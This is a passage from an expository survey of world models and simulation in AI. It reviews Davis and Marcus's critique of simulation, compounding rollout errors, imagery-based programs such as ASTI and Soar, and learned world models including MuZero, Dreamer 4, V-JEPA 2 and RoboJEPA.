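| Running a model | The system predicts a state, then uses that state to predict the next | It steps the stack forward under each grip before it moves |
| Rendering a model | The system turns a state into an image | It generates a picture of the fallen stack |

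The arguments for simulation support these abilities to different degrees. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent needs a model to pursue many goals. Trying out actions in advance usually means running the model, although a formula that gives the outcome directly would avoid the risk of trying them for real just as well. Neither requires rendering, though rendering might still help with a question about appearance that nobody anticipated, such as what shape is inside a capital A.

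Much of the disagreement about world models comes from using the term for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and predictive models, and that some think a policy for choosing actions implicitly contains a world model. *Physical AI* (2026) sets the practical standard that a model's internal state must preserve the answers to a stated set of questions, to a stated accuracy and over a stated period, but need not reproduce everything the system observed. By this standard, a model built to predict whether a stack of plates will fall can be complete without recording the plates' colour.

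### Davis and Marcus's case against simulation

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who also criticized the physics-engine theory of human minds, make a similar case about machines in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*. They object mainly to running a model, not to having one. They accept that simulation works well when the task is prediction, the information is complete, a good theory of the domain exists, and distances and times do not vary too widely. They argue that these conditions often do not hold in everyday reasoning.

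In one example, Davis and Marcus ask whether several objects shut in a box are still inside after someone shakes it violently. To answer by simulation, a program needs the shape, weight and starting position of every object, and a record of how the box moved. It also has to use very small time steps. Davis and Marcus calculate that if one compact disc falls a metre onto another, a program with steps longer than a third of a millisecond can miss the collision and let the discs pass through each other.

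Suppose that the box holds ten objects and the shaking lasts ten seconds. Steps of a third of a millisecond make 30,000 steps. A simple program that checks every pair of objects, and every object against the six sides of the box, makes

$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} + 10 \times 6 = 105$$

checks per step, or about 3.2 million in all. With twenty objects, it makes 310 checks per step. That covers only one way of shaking the box. If the program misses a collision with a side, it may even report that an object escaped. A rule gives the answer at once: an object in a closed container stays in it.

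This rule also works when a simulation could not begin. Davis and Marcus describe a locked suitcase that an airline loses on the way to Chicago and finds three days later in Dallas, battered but intact. Nobody knows what happened to it, but the shirt its owner packed must still be inside. Similarly, they point out that a person who has no idea how eels swim can still be sure that an eel in a closed tank is still there.

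Generalisation is a related problem. A simulator can handle many scenes of the kind it was built for, but it cannot simulate materials it has no theory of. Someone on a beach who finds a strange green object with white stuff in a hollow at the top can't predict exactly what will happen when they lift it, but they can be confident that the white stuff won't turn into a canary. Davis and Marcus argue that a simulator cannot readily draw such conclusions. Many other tasks are not predictions, such as inferring from a dripping bucket that it has a small hole, or designing a terrarium that lets in air but keeps a toad from jumping out.

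Davis and Marcus acknowledge, however, that the closed-box rule fails for water in a paper bag or a gorilla in a balsa-wood cage. Someone judging whether a heavy bottle would burst out of a shaken cardboard box may have to estimate how hard it will hit the sides, which calls for simulation or something close to it. Davis and Marcus also admit that rule-based programs have had only limited success with physical reasoning. Their examples are strong evidence against using simulation for everything, but much weaker evidence against combining it with rules. Davis and Marcus expect a complete system to combine several methods.

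The critique also assumes an engine that needs a full description of the scene. A learned world model can start from a partial view and predict without listing every object, though this alone doesn't make its predictions reliable.

### Compounding errors and possible remedies

A mistake early in a rollout can spoil everything after it. If each step is right with probability $p$, mistakes are independent and no later step corrects them, the chance that all $k$ steps are right is

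$$p^k$$

A model that is right 95% of the time at each step has a chance of only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ of getting a 20-step rollout entirely right:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

The calculation can be too pessimistic. A program that gets a marble's path in a bowl slightly wrong can still predict that it will come to rest at the bottom, because slightly different paths all end there. Small errors matter more for a rolling die, since a tiny difference in how it leaves the hand can change the number it shows. A rollout may also contain errors that don't affect the decision, such as errors about web pages the agent never visits. Any chain of reasoning whose steps depend on one another can fail in the same way as a simulation, but the closed-box rule needs only one step,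 however long the box is shaken.

Errors can also be systematic. Davis and Marcus describe a simulated pendulum that swings higher and higher because the program updates its position and speed too crudely. For small swings, each step of length $\Delta$ widens the swing by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{2\pi\Delta}{T}\right)^2}$$

where $T$ is the time for one full swing. If $T$ is 2 seconds and $\Delta$ is a hundredth of a second, the factor is about 1.0005, which looks harmless. After 20 seconds, or 2,000 steps, the pendulum is swinging about 2.7 times as wide as it should.

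When the starting point is uncertain, the usual remedy is to run the simulation many times with added noise, as the model of Battaglia and colleagues does. LeCun's proposed world model would similarly predict several plausible futures. This sampling represents uncertainty, but it does not remove a systematic error. If the simulator wrongly makes a pendulum gain height, it will do so in every run.

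Simulation can also miss rare dangers. Davis and Marcus imagine standing under a scaffold with a tool balanced on its edge. If the tool has a 2% chance of hitting the person below, there is a 36% chance that none of a program's 50 independent runs will include a hit. More runs would reduce that chance, but some situations are hard to sample at all. To estimate how many turns will remove a nut from a bolt, a program must generate nuts and bolts that fit each other, and randomly chosen shapes almost never will. Generating matching pairs requires knowledge of how threads work, which the simulation was supposed to supply.

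LeCun wants models to predict abstract states instead of every position. These states would keep only the information relevant to the task, at several levels of detail, so that a model could cover a long period in a few large steps. If every step, large or small, is right 95% of the time, replacing twenty small steps with four large ones raises the chance of an error-free rollout from 36% to 81%.

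The difficulty with abstract simulation is choosing what to leave out. Davis and Marcus point out that a weight on a string can be treated as a single point for one purpose, but not if the string might tangle or snap. LeCun assigns this choice to a module he calls the configurator, and he leaves open how to train the world model. A simulation that is abstract enough also becomes a rule. A model of the shaken box with only two states, "inside" and "outside", and one transition, "stays inside while the lid is closed", is the rule that Davis and Marcus recommend. The two sides therefore disagree more about detailed models than about abstract ones.

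An agent can also use short rollouts, in which it predicts only a few steps ahead, acts, observes the result and predicts again. LeCun borrows this method from control engineers, who have used it since the 1950s. Each observation replaces a predicted state with a real one, so errors have less time to build up. A separate module, the critic, estimates how well things will go after the rollout ends.

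This works well for a robot that can adjust its grip as a plate starts to slip. It helps less when the first action can't be undone, or when the agent has to decide before it can observe anything, as Craik's engineer does before building a bridge. It also relies on the critic to estimate the distant future, and a poor estimate can lead the agent to choose the wrong first step.

### Negation, quantity and proof

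Most of these examples involve objects that move. It is less clear how a simulation could represent that a plate is not cracked, that most plates are clean, or that there is no largest prime number. A theory that bases all thought on simulation has to explain how people understand such statements.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason by constructing mental models of the possibilities that a set of statements allows. Suppose someone learns that the cup, the plate, or both are broken. This allows three possibilities: only the cup is broken, only the plate is, or both are. If they then learn that the cup is not broken, only the second possibility remains, so the plate must be broken. A conclusion follows if it holds in every remaining possibility. On this account, problems with more possibilities should be harder.

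Like Craik's models, a mental model of this kind need not be a picture. Johnson-Laird accepts that it needs a symbol for "not", because no picture of an intact cup by itself means that the cup isn't broken. The example involves no change over time, so the reasoner builds models without running them. Theorists who think people reason by formal rules can reply that a list of possibilities, with a symbol for negation and a procedure for crossing items off, is close to formal logic.

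The number of possibilities is another difficulty. Twenty statements that can each be true or false have more than a million combinations. Johnson-Laird answers that people consider only a few and therefore make mistakes. This is plausible for people, but it is no reason to give a machine the same limit. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2019) instead trace the limitations of automated reasoning partly to the early ambition to build programs that prove theorems in mathematical logic.

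Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbol systems (1999) holds that people understand a concept by partly re-creating the sensory and motor activity that goes with it. Thinking about a plate involves some of the activity of seeing and holding one. To understand that something is false, a person can simulate it and notice that the simulation doesn't match the situation. This reasonably explains how people understand "there is no plate on the table", because they can compare an imagined plate with the empty table. It is harder to apply to "no plate in any kitchen is unbreakable", which nobody can check against a single scene.

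Kugele (2023), in *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, credits simulation theories with explaining how people plan and imagine things that are not present, which theories based only on immediate reactions do not explain. But he calls the simulation theories' accounts of abstract concepts largely untenable, and notes that few researchers have turned these theories into well-specified computer models. His solution combines perceptual simulations with representations that are not tied to any sense.

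Geometry shows why a combination is attractive. To find the sum of the angles inside a hexagon, a person can picture lines from one corner to the others, which divide it into four triangles. Each triangle's angles add up to 180°, so the total is 720°. The same method divides a convex polygon with $m$ sides into $m-2$ triangles, which gives

$$(m-2) \times 180^\circ$$

The interior angles of a polygon with 1,000 sides add up to 179,640°. Hardly anyone could picture this polygon clearly enough to distinguish it from one with 999 sides, a limit that Descartes pointed out in the seventeenth century. The picture helps a person find the method, but the result for every $m$ comes from seeing that the number of sides in the picture doesn't matter.

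A computer can check a formal version of this proof by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, without drawing a polygon or representing one changing over time. So checking proofs is a kind of reasoning that needs neither images nor a simulation of what the proof is about. Finding a proof may be different, because a person or program has to choose which lines to try, and a picture of the hexagon can suggest where to start.

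## Programs with a hand-built image store or physics engine

Programs that use images or simulations can show how much these add in practice, which arguments of principle can't. They also have an advantage over people as evidence, because a programmer can look up what a program stores and how the program uses it, while a psychologist has to infer the format of a thought from behaviour and brain activity.

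### When a program has imagery

Many programs draw pictures for their users and make no use of the pictures themselves. Kunda (2018), in *Visual mental imagery*, a survey of programs that reason with images, sets three conditions for saying that a program uses imagery:

- It stores information in an array whose layout matches the layout of what it represents. The cells can hold colours, as in a photograph, or labels. The row "cat, dog, horse" shows that the dog is between the other two animals.
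- The stored images differ from the program's current input. On a stricter reading, the program must also be able to create and change them itself.
- The images help to solve the task. To check this, Kunda suggests asking whether the program would do worse if somebody deleted them.

The third condition applies the reasoning behind Kosslyn's magnetic-pulse experiment to programs. That experiment disrupted people's visual cortex to see whether they then did worse. A program also needs operations that work on the images. Most programs in the survey can shift, enlarge or rotate an image, or combine two images by overlaying them, keeping only the overlap, or subtracting one from the other.

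Some programs that seem to imagine things fail these conditions. In 1972, G. W. Baylor built one that solved puzzles about painted blocks. In one puzzle, a 2-inch cube with two adjacent red sides and four green sides is cut into eight 1-inch cubes. How many of these have three unpainted faces? The answer is eight, because every piece comes from a corner and has three faces that were inside the block. The program constructed the block, cut it and inspected the pieces. But it stored the block as lists of corner points, so Kunda does not count it as using imagery. It is closer to simulation without imagery. Programs that hold a scene as coordinates in 3D modelling software fall into what she calls a grey area, because they can produce an image but may never reason with it.

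### Solving an intelligence test with images

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which each problem shows a grid of patterns with one missing, and the person chooses the missing pattern from a set of answers. Psychologists commonly believed that imagery could solve only the easiest problems and that the rest required reasoning in propositions. Kunda and her colleagues tested this by building a program, ASTI, that works only with images.

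Real items use abstract patterns, but letters make the steps easier to follow. Suppose that a two-by-two grid has a capital L at the top left, its mirror image at the top right and a capital F at the bottom left. The answers show the F in different orientations. The program works as follows:

1. It applies each transformation in its library to the L and measures how closely the result matches the image at the top right. The library contains eight ways of turning or flipping an image, including leaving it alone, and a few ways of combining images. Flipping the L left to right gives an exact match.
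2. It does the same down the left column. Flipping the L top to bottom gives most of an F, but without the middle bar, so this match is worse. The program keeps the left-to-right flip.
3. It applies that flip to the F, which produces an image found nowhere in the grid.
4. It compares the new image with each answer and chooses the most similar one, the mirrored F.

If $A$ is the L, $B$ its mirror image, $C$ the F and $T$ the library, the program looks for

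$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t \in T}\ \text{sim}\big(t(A), B\big), \qquad D = t^{*}(C)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how alike two images are, $t^{*}$ is the transformation that makes the match closest, and $D$ is the predicted answer. In a three-by-three grid, it averages the similarity over both complete rows, so a transformation has to explain both. If the third pattern in each row is the first two overlaid, the program discovers this by trying that combination.

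Kunda, in *AI, visual imagery, and a case study* (2020), reports that successive versions solved 38, 50 and 57 of the 60 problems on the standard test. The average American scores about 40 at age 12 and 49 at age 16. The later versions had more transformations and more ways of comparing patterns, so some of the improvement came from what the programmers added.

The score of 50 was the first proof that operations on images are enough to do this well. ASTI depends on its images, but the score does not show that the test requires them. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved similar problems by converting each drawing into relations such as INSIDE(P2, P1), and later programs have solved Raven's problems from such descriptions.

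Kunda's colleagues wrote a solver that uses images differently. It tries each answer in the gap, describes every image as a patchwork of fragments from its neighbour, and chooses the answer whose patchwork is most like those in the complete rows. It solved 50 problems when ambiguous results counted in its favour, and 38 when a fixed method resolved them.

Another program used a neural network that had learned to fill in missing parts of photographs. The network filled the gap in the grid, and the program chose the answer most similar to the result. The program solved 25 problems, about as many as an average eight-year-old, although the network's training included no line drawings. The score is low, but nobody had given the network a library of transformations.

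### Imagery in Soar

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes intended to support intelligent behaviour in any task. It makes decisions using symbols such as ON(A, table). In *Imagery in Cognitive Architecture* (2011), Wintermute argues that general systems like Soar face two problems that imagery can reduce.

The perceptual abstraction problem is that no fixed set of symbols seems to capture what matters in every task. Suppose an agent has to place three blocks on a row of pedestals, in a certain order and as far to the left as possible. A neighbouring block or pedestal may keep a block from fitting, and symbols such as ON don't record this. A programmer could add a symbol for "would collide if moved there", but the next task would need a different one. Wintermute's extension to Soar instead keeps a detailed record of where everything is. The agent places an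 imagined copy of the block on the pedestal, and the system checks whether it overlaps anything, which is a simple test that works in any task.

The irreducibility problem is that some tasks cannot be turned into a search through symbolic states. A car can't move sideways, so whether it can reach a parking space depends on the exact curve it follows. Wintermute's agent handles this by growing a tree of positions that the car can reach. It picks a random point, finds the nearest position in the tree from which that point lies ahead, and simulates steering towards it. If the simulated car hits nothing, the agent adds its new position to the tree. Over 100 trials on one map, the agent found a route after extending the tree 12 times on average, though it only planned routes and didn't drive a car. Roboticists had developed this algorithm for practical reasons unrelated to imagery, which suggests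 that simulating detailed movement is useful outside Soar too.

Wintermute also compared agents with and without imagery on *Frogger II*, an Atari game in which a frog has to cross water without touching moving obstacles. Both agents learned by trial and error, and both described the game with similar symbols, such as the frog's row and whether an obstacle was next to it. The agent without imagery chose its move from a description of the current scene, while the agent with imagery imagined the result of each possible move and chose from descriptions of those results. After training, the agent with imagery won 70% of the winnable games and the other won 45%.

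This is good evidence that looking one step ahead makes a coarse description more useful, but weaker evidence for imagery itself. The winning agent also had hand-written rules for how the frog and the obstacles move, so part of its advantage may come from that extra knowledge. Its imagined scene consisted of labelled shapes with coordinates, which again puts it in Kunda's grey area.

### Calling a physics engine

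Some early programs simulated physics within an image. Kunda describes WHISPER, presented by Brian Funt in 1980, which used interactions between neighbouring units in a network to work out whether blocks would topple. A program that uses a physics engine works from a list of objects instead. To answer a question, it infers the scene, runs the engine, and reads the answer off the result.

Suppose someone asks whether a cup near the edge of a table will fall if a child bumps the table. The program first has to create a cup and a table, perhaps from a stored library of typical objects, turn "near the edge" into a distance, and choose a force for the bump. It then runs the engine and checks whether the cup ends up on the floor. Because the description fits many scenes and the engine needs a specific one, programs that build scenes from text have constructed several scenes or assigned probabilities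 to where the objects might be. If the cup falls in 14 out of 20 scenes, the program can answer that it will probably fall. According to the human physics-engine theory, people make such judgments in the same way.

Each stage can go wrong independently. If a program infers the scene correctly 80% of the time, and the other two stages each work 95% of the time, all three succeed in only

$$0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.72$$

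or 72% of cases. An excellent engine therefore can't make up for a poor reading of the scene. Researchers have often avoided that stage. Battaglia and colleagues gave their model the true positions of the blocks with noise added, and Wintermute assumed that his agents had an accurate spatial description.

Ying and colleagues' model of social perception matched people's judgements of goals much better with its physics engine than without it. This comparison measures agreement with people, however, and a machine might reach correct answers another way. Researchers have also connected simulators to language models, as in *Mind's Eye* (2022), which grounds the model's reasoning in a simulation.

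### Choosing between a simulator and a chain of thought

A system that can both simulate and reason in words has to decide when to do each. Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, presented a system that makes this decision for questions about videos of flowing liquids and bouncing balls. They based it on the hybrid accounts of human reasoning, in which people weigh the benefit of simulating against the effort. The system's simulator is a fine-tuned version of LTX-Video, a model that generates video, rather than a physics engine with explicit objects and laws.

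One question is which container the light blue fluid would flow into if the pink stick were removed. A small neural network, the controller, chooses a method based on the question's text and the first frame of the video. If it chooses chain of thought, a vision-language model reasons about the original video in words. If it chooses simulation, Google's Gemini 3 Pro determines what to change, and an image generator removes the stick from the picture. LTX-Video then generates a video of what happens next, and a vision-language model uses that video to answer the question.

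To train the controller, the researchers had a vision-language model answer each training question five times by each method. The controller learned to predict

$$y = \frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{p_{\text{sim}} + p_{\text{cot}}}$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $p_{\text{cot}}$ are the proportions of correct answers with simulation and with chain of thought. If simulation was right four times out of five and chain of thought twice, $y$ is $0.8/1.2 \approx 0.67$. The controller chooses simulation only when its estimate of $y$ is above 0.53. The two methods are equally accurate at 0.5, and the other 0.03 is a penalty for the cost of simulating. In effect, simulation has to look about 13% more likely to be right, since $0.53/0.47 \approx 1.13$. The researchers set this penalty by hand, so it is not a measurement of computing time.

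Simulation and chain of thought each did better on some types of question. On "what if" questions about liquids, simulation beat chain of thought by 10 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a much smaller model. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, such as whether one is much less plastic than another, chain of thought beat simulation by 27 points. The results for predictions were mixed. The combined system had the best average accuracy with either model. With Gemini, its controller sent 48% of the "what if" questions to simulation, compared with 28% of those about properties and 23% of the predictions, although nobody had labelled the questions by type.

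These results support using both methods, but the advantage of simulation is less secure than it looks. A 10-point gap on the 116 "what if" questions about liquids amounts to about 12 questions. Setting Gemini to reason less as it read the generated videos raised its accuracy on these questions just as much, from 44% to 54%. Some of Qwen's gain may also have come from Gemini, which planned the changes to the picture for both models.

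Wang and colleagues also prompted Gemini to judge whether each question needed a simulation. It nearly always answered no, which made it useless as a controller. But a controller trained on Qwen's answers also worked when Gemini answered the questions. A capable model may therefore be unable to identify when a simulator would help it, even if a much smaller network can learn to do so.

### What people have to supply

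All these programs depend on things that people worked out beforehand:

| Program | Objects | Operations | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTI | The layout of the grid and its answers | A library of flips, turns and combinations | None needed |
| *Frogger II* agent | Labels and game-specific code to find objects | A fixed set of spatial checks | Rules for how the frog and obstacles move |
| Car planner | Shapes of the car and its surroundings | Steps for growing the tree | Equations for steering |
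| Simulator with chain of thought | Found by trained models | Prompts for changing the scene | Learned from video |

A person also has to define the task for these programs. *Understanding the Role of Visual Mental Imagery in Intelligence* (Kunda, 2017) describes R2, an architecture that uses stored images and imagery operations for four different tests, including Raven's and a paper-folding test. Each test has its own hand-written procedures, which R2 selects using a label on the problem, so a shared store of images does not by itself make a program general. People, by contrast, can often work out what an unfamiliar test requires from a single example.

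It is also unclear how well such programs would work on larger problems. Kunda found that researchers had tested some of them on only a few examples, and others hardly at all. Adding a new kind of object or movement usually requires more programming. For example, the car's equations don't describe how a rope bends.

A program could avoid some of this work by learning its operations. One early network learned simple transformations from simulated sequences of wireframe images. A later robot learned mental rotation in a simulated environment by turning objects and recording how their appearance changed. Most of this research covered only basic movements such as rotation and scaling. In 2020, Kunda saw more promise in networks that learn to predict video, including some for robots handling rope, because they can learn how objects move without hand-written physics.

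## Agents and video models that learn to predict the world

A learned world model gets its rules for how things move from experience, whereas in most of the programs described so far, a person wrote them. A network predicts what will follow an action, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the prediction and what happened. Designers still choose what the network predicts, and the main designs differ in how much of the scene they leave out.

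Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, such as points in a game. The program's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its value estimate is a prediction of the total reward it will collect from a given situation onward. Model-free programs learn a policy or a value estimate directly, without predicting how the world will change.

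### MuZero: predicting only what matters for the next move

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, searches ahead using the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which has to learn a substitute for the rules. It consists of three functions:

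$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$, which is an array of numbers. Given a hidden state and a possible action $a^k$, $g$ returns a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. The function $f$ takes any hidden state and returns move probabilities $p^k$ and a value estimate $v^k$.

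To choose a move in Go, MuZero goes through these steps:

1. It converts the board into the hidden state $s^0$.
2. It picks a promising move and uses $g$ to compute the hidden state that would follow, then picks a reply, and so on until it reaches a move it has not yet tried.
3. It adds the resulting state to a tree of possibilities, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update the average value of every move on the path.
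4. It repeats this 800 times, returning more often to moves that look good.
5. It plays a move with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it. If 600 of the 800 visits went through one move, MuZero plays that move 75% of the time.

For training, MuZero stores the games it has played. The algorithm takes a position from one of them, runs $g$ forward for five steps using the moves that MuZero really made, and adjusts all three functions together to reduce the error

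$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\, \ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big]$$

Here $u$ is the reward that followed, $z$ is the eventual result of the game, $\pi$ is the share of visits that each move received in the search, and each $\ell$ measures a mismatch. In video games, $z$ instead combines the next few rewards with a later value estimate. The last term trains $f$ to immediately recommend the moves that the search found only after 800 tries, so the next search starts from better recommendations.

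This objective doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a board, and nobody can turn it back into one. MuZero therefore runs a model without rendering anything, yet it matched AlphaZero in all three board games. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which was model-free. When both kinds of program had much less experience of the games, a version of MuZero scored 731% and the best model-free program scored 431%.

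These programs differ in more than their use of a model. In a closer comparison, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's network with a model-free objective and removed the search. On the game *Ms. Pacman*, this version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

### Planning during learning and planning when acting

MuZero searches ahead both while it learns and when it plays afterwards. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full MuZero:

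| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead, for learning only) | 46.7% |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

About four fifths of the gain from deep search came from using it during training. Searching during training improves what the policy learns to imitate and leads the program into situations that are more useful to learn from. After training, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. In most of the other tasks, the trained policy could act almost as well without search. Schwartz and Black found something similar in people, who simulated a chain of gears at first and stopped once they had found a rule.

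The search didn't have to be deep, either. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance even in Go and *Sokoban*. Too much search could lower performance. When the researchers let trained programs run up to 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below the usual one, possibly because errors in the model compounded.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether a better model would help by replacing the learned model with the game's real simulator, but the median gain was only about 2 points. They also trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a game like *Pac-Man* and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. The real simulator helped more, but scores with it levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Search relies on a value estimate to judge the states it reaches, and that estimate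 was poor in unfamiliar mazes.

This is a problem for the argument that simulation makes a system flexible. In these experiments, a perfect simulator could not make up for poor judgement of the simulated outcomes. Hamrick and colleagues add that if the policy and value estimate do carry over to new situations, it is unclear whether a model is needed at all. However, their tasks were mostly deterministic, and each program learned only one. A robot that must use the same knowledge for many goals may gain more from a model, as LeCun argued.

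### Dreamer: practising inside imagined rollouts

Programs in the Dreamer family use their world model mainly for practice. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the model learns to compress each camera or game image into a compact state from which it can reconstruct the image, and to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The policy then trains on sequences generated by this model. Usually, the improved policy collects new experience in the real environment for the world model to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

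A version called DreamerV3 became the first program to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human examples, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The paper also found that learning to reconstruct images contributed more to the program's internal states than learning to predict rewards. This seems to conflict with MuZero, which works without reconstructing anything. When Hamrick and colleagues added reconstruction to MuZero, its model became slightly more accurate, but its behavior changed little. Reconstruction may matter most when rewards are too rare to teach a network much, as they are when collecting diamonds.

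DreamerV3 could practise in the game itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave its successor, Dreamer 4, only 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A robot may be in a similar position, because letting a half-trained policy act in the real world can be dangerous. Training had three phases:

1. One network learned to compress the video, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and from the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
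2. The second network also learned to copy the human players' actions and to predict the reward for a given task.
3. The policy practised in imagination. Starting from a moment in the recordings, it chose an action, the world model generated the next frame, and the policy chose again.

Suppose that the program's value estimate at some moment in a rollout is 0.4, and that the rest of the rollout turns out to be worth 0.6. The difference,

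$$A_t = R_t - v_t = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$$

is positive, so training makes the action at that moment more likely. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of $A_t$, and a penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from what human players do. Once training is over, the policy acts immediately. It does not try out alternatives before each move.

The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. No earlier program had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. A sequence of prompts led the agent through the intermediate tasks, so it didn't have to work out what finding a diamond requires. A reward loses 0.3% of its value for each step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for only about a twentieth of its full value ($0.997^{1000} \approx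 0.05$). By comparison, people take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a task and outputs actions without first predicting their results. They built this model from Gemma 3, a vision-language model trained with far more data and computation than Dreamer 4, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. A second comparison isolates the effect of imagination better, because it used the same world-model network before and after the third phase, practice in imagination. The practice raised the success rate, made the agent faster, and helped most with the hardest items. Even before that practice, agents that learned to copy human players did better using the world model's representations than using Gemma's.

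*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside a world model can learn to exploit the model's errors. For example, if the model wrongly lets a player dig through bedrock, the policy may learn to do so and then fail in the real game.

To test Dreamer 4's world model, people played inside it and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier *Minecraft* model. When a player placed a few blocks, Oasis often generated large structures that looked like *Minecraft* but did not follow from the player's actions. Dreamer 4 could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it sometimes wrongly changed items in the player's inventory.

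Generated worlds of this kind are now a consumer product. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes photorealistic worlds that users create from text and images, then explore and change in real time. Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced access for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November. A user's ability to walk around in such a world shows that the model responds to actions immediately, but does not show whether objects in it behave correctly.

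### JEPA: predicting features instead of pixels

A model that predicts every pixel in a video of a field has to place each blade of grass, even though the exact positions are impossible to know in advance. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts abstract features instead of pixels, so it can represent the path of a ball and ignore the grass.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. The algorithm hides parts of a video $y$, leaving the visible part $x$. An encoder $E$ turns $x$ into features, and a predictor $P$ uses them to predict the features of the hidden parts. Training reduces

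$$\big\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \big\|_1$$

where $\Delta$ marks which parts are missing, $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. This objective has an obvious loophole. An encoder that gave every video the same features would make prediction perfect and useless. Using a slow copy to compute the targets, and not adjusting that copy directly to reduce the error, prevents this.

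Video from the internet doesn't record what anybody's muscles or motors were doing. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal. At each step, it does the following:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal image.
2. It generates 800 random candidate actions and predicts the features that each would lead to.
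3. It keeps the candidates whose predicted features are closest to the goal's, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, looks again and starts over.

In two laboratories that were not in its training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a vision-language-action model that had learned from many more robot recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. People also supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and had to find a camera position that worked.

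Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action and never completed the task with either object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many candidates. Each prediction therefore took 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Part of this 150-fold difference must come from size, as Cosmos had 7 billion adjustable parameters and V-JEPA 2's predictor had 300 million. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes JEPA's usefulness for planning to the combination of predicting features and taking actions into account.

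### Larger JEPA models for robots

The largest model of this kind so far is RoboJEPA, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues presented in October 2026. They trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. The error in the models' rollouts fell along a smooth curve as training computation increased. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters also predicted the error of the two larger ones.

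Models could move the arm to a target after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, and could do so while holding an object after about three times as many. They could move the arm around an obstacle after between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, and push an object towards a target after about $10^{22}$. Predicting what happens to other objects thus took roughly a hundred times as much training as predicting the arm's own movement.

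At first, larger models were not reliably better at getting round the obstacle. They had trained on rollouts of only two steps, and a robot that always moves straight towards its goal gets stuck. The researchers then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step rollouts, in which the model had to predict from its own earlier predictions. Rollout errors fell, and success rose steadily with training. This suggests that models can learn to limit compounding errors, though the sharper images used in the new phase may explain some of the improvement.

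On a real arm, the researchers compared RoboJEPA with two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence:

| Success rate | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
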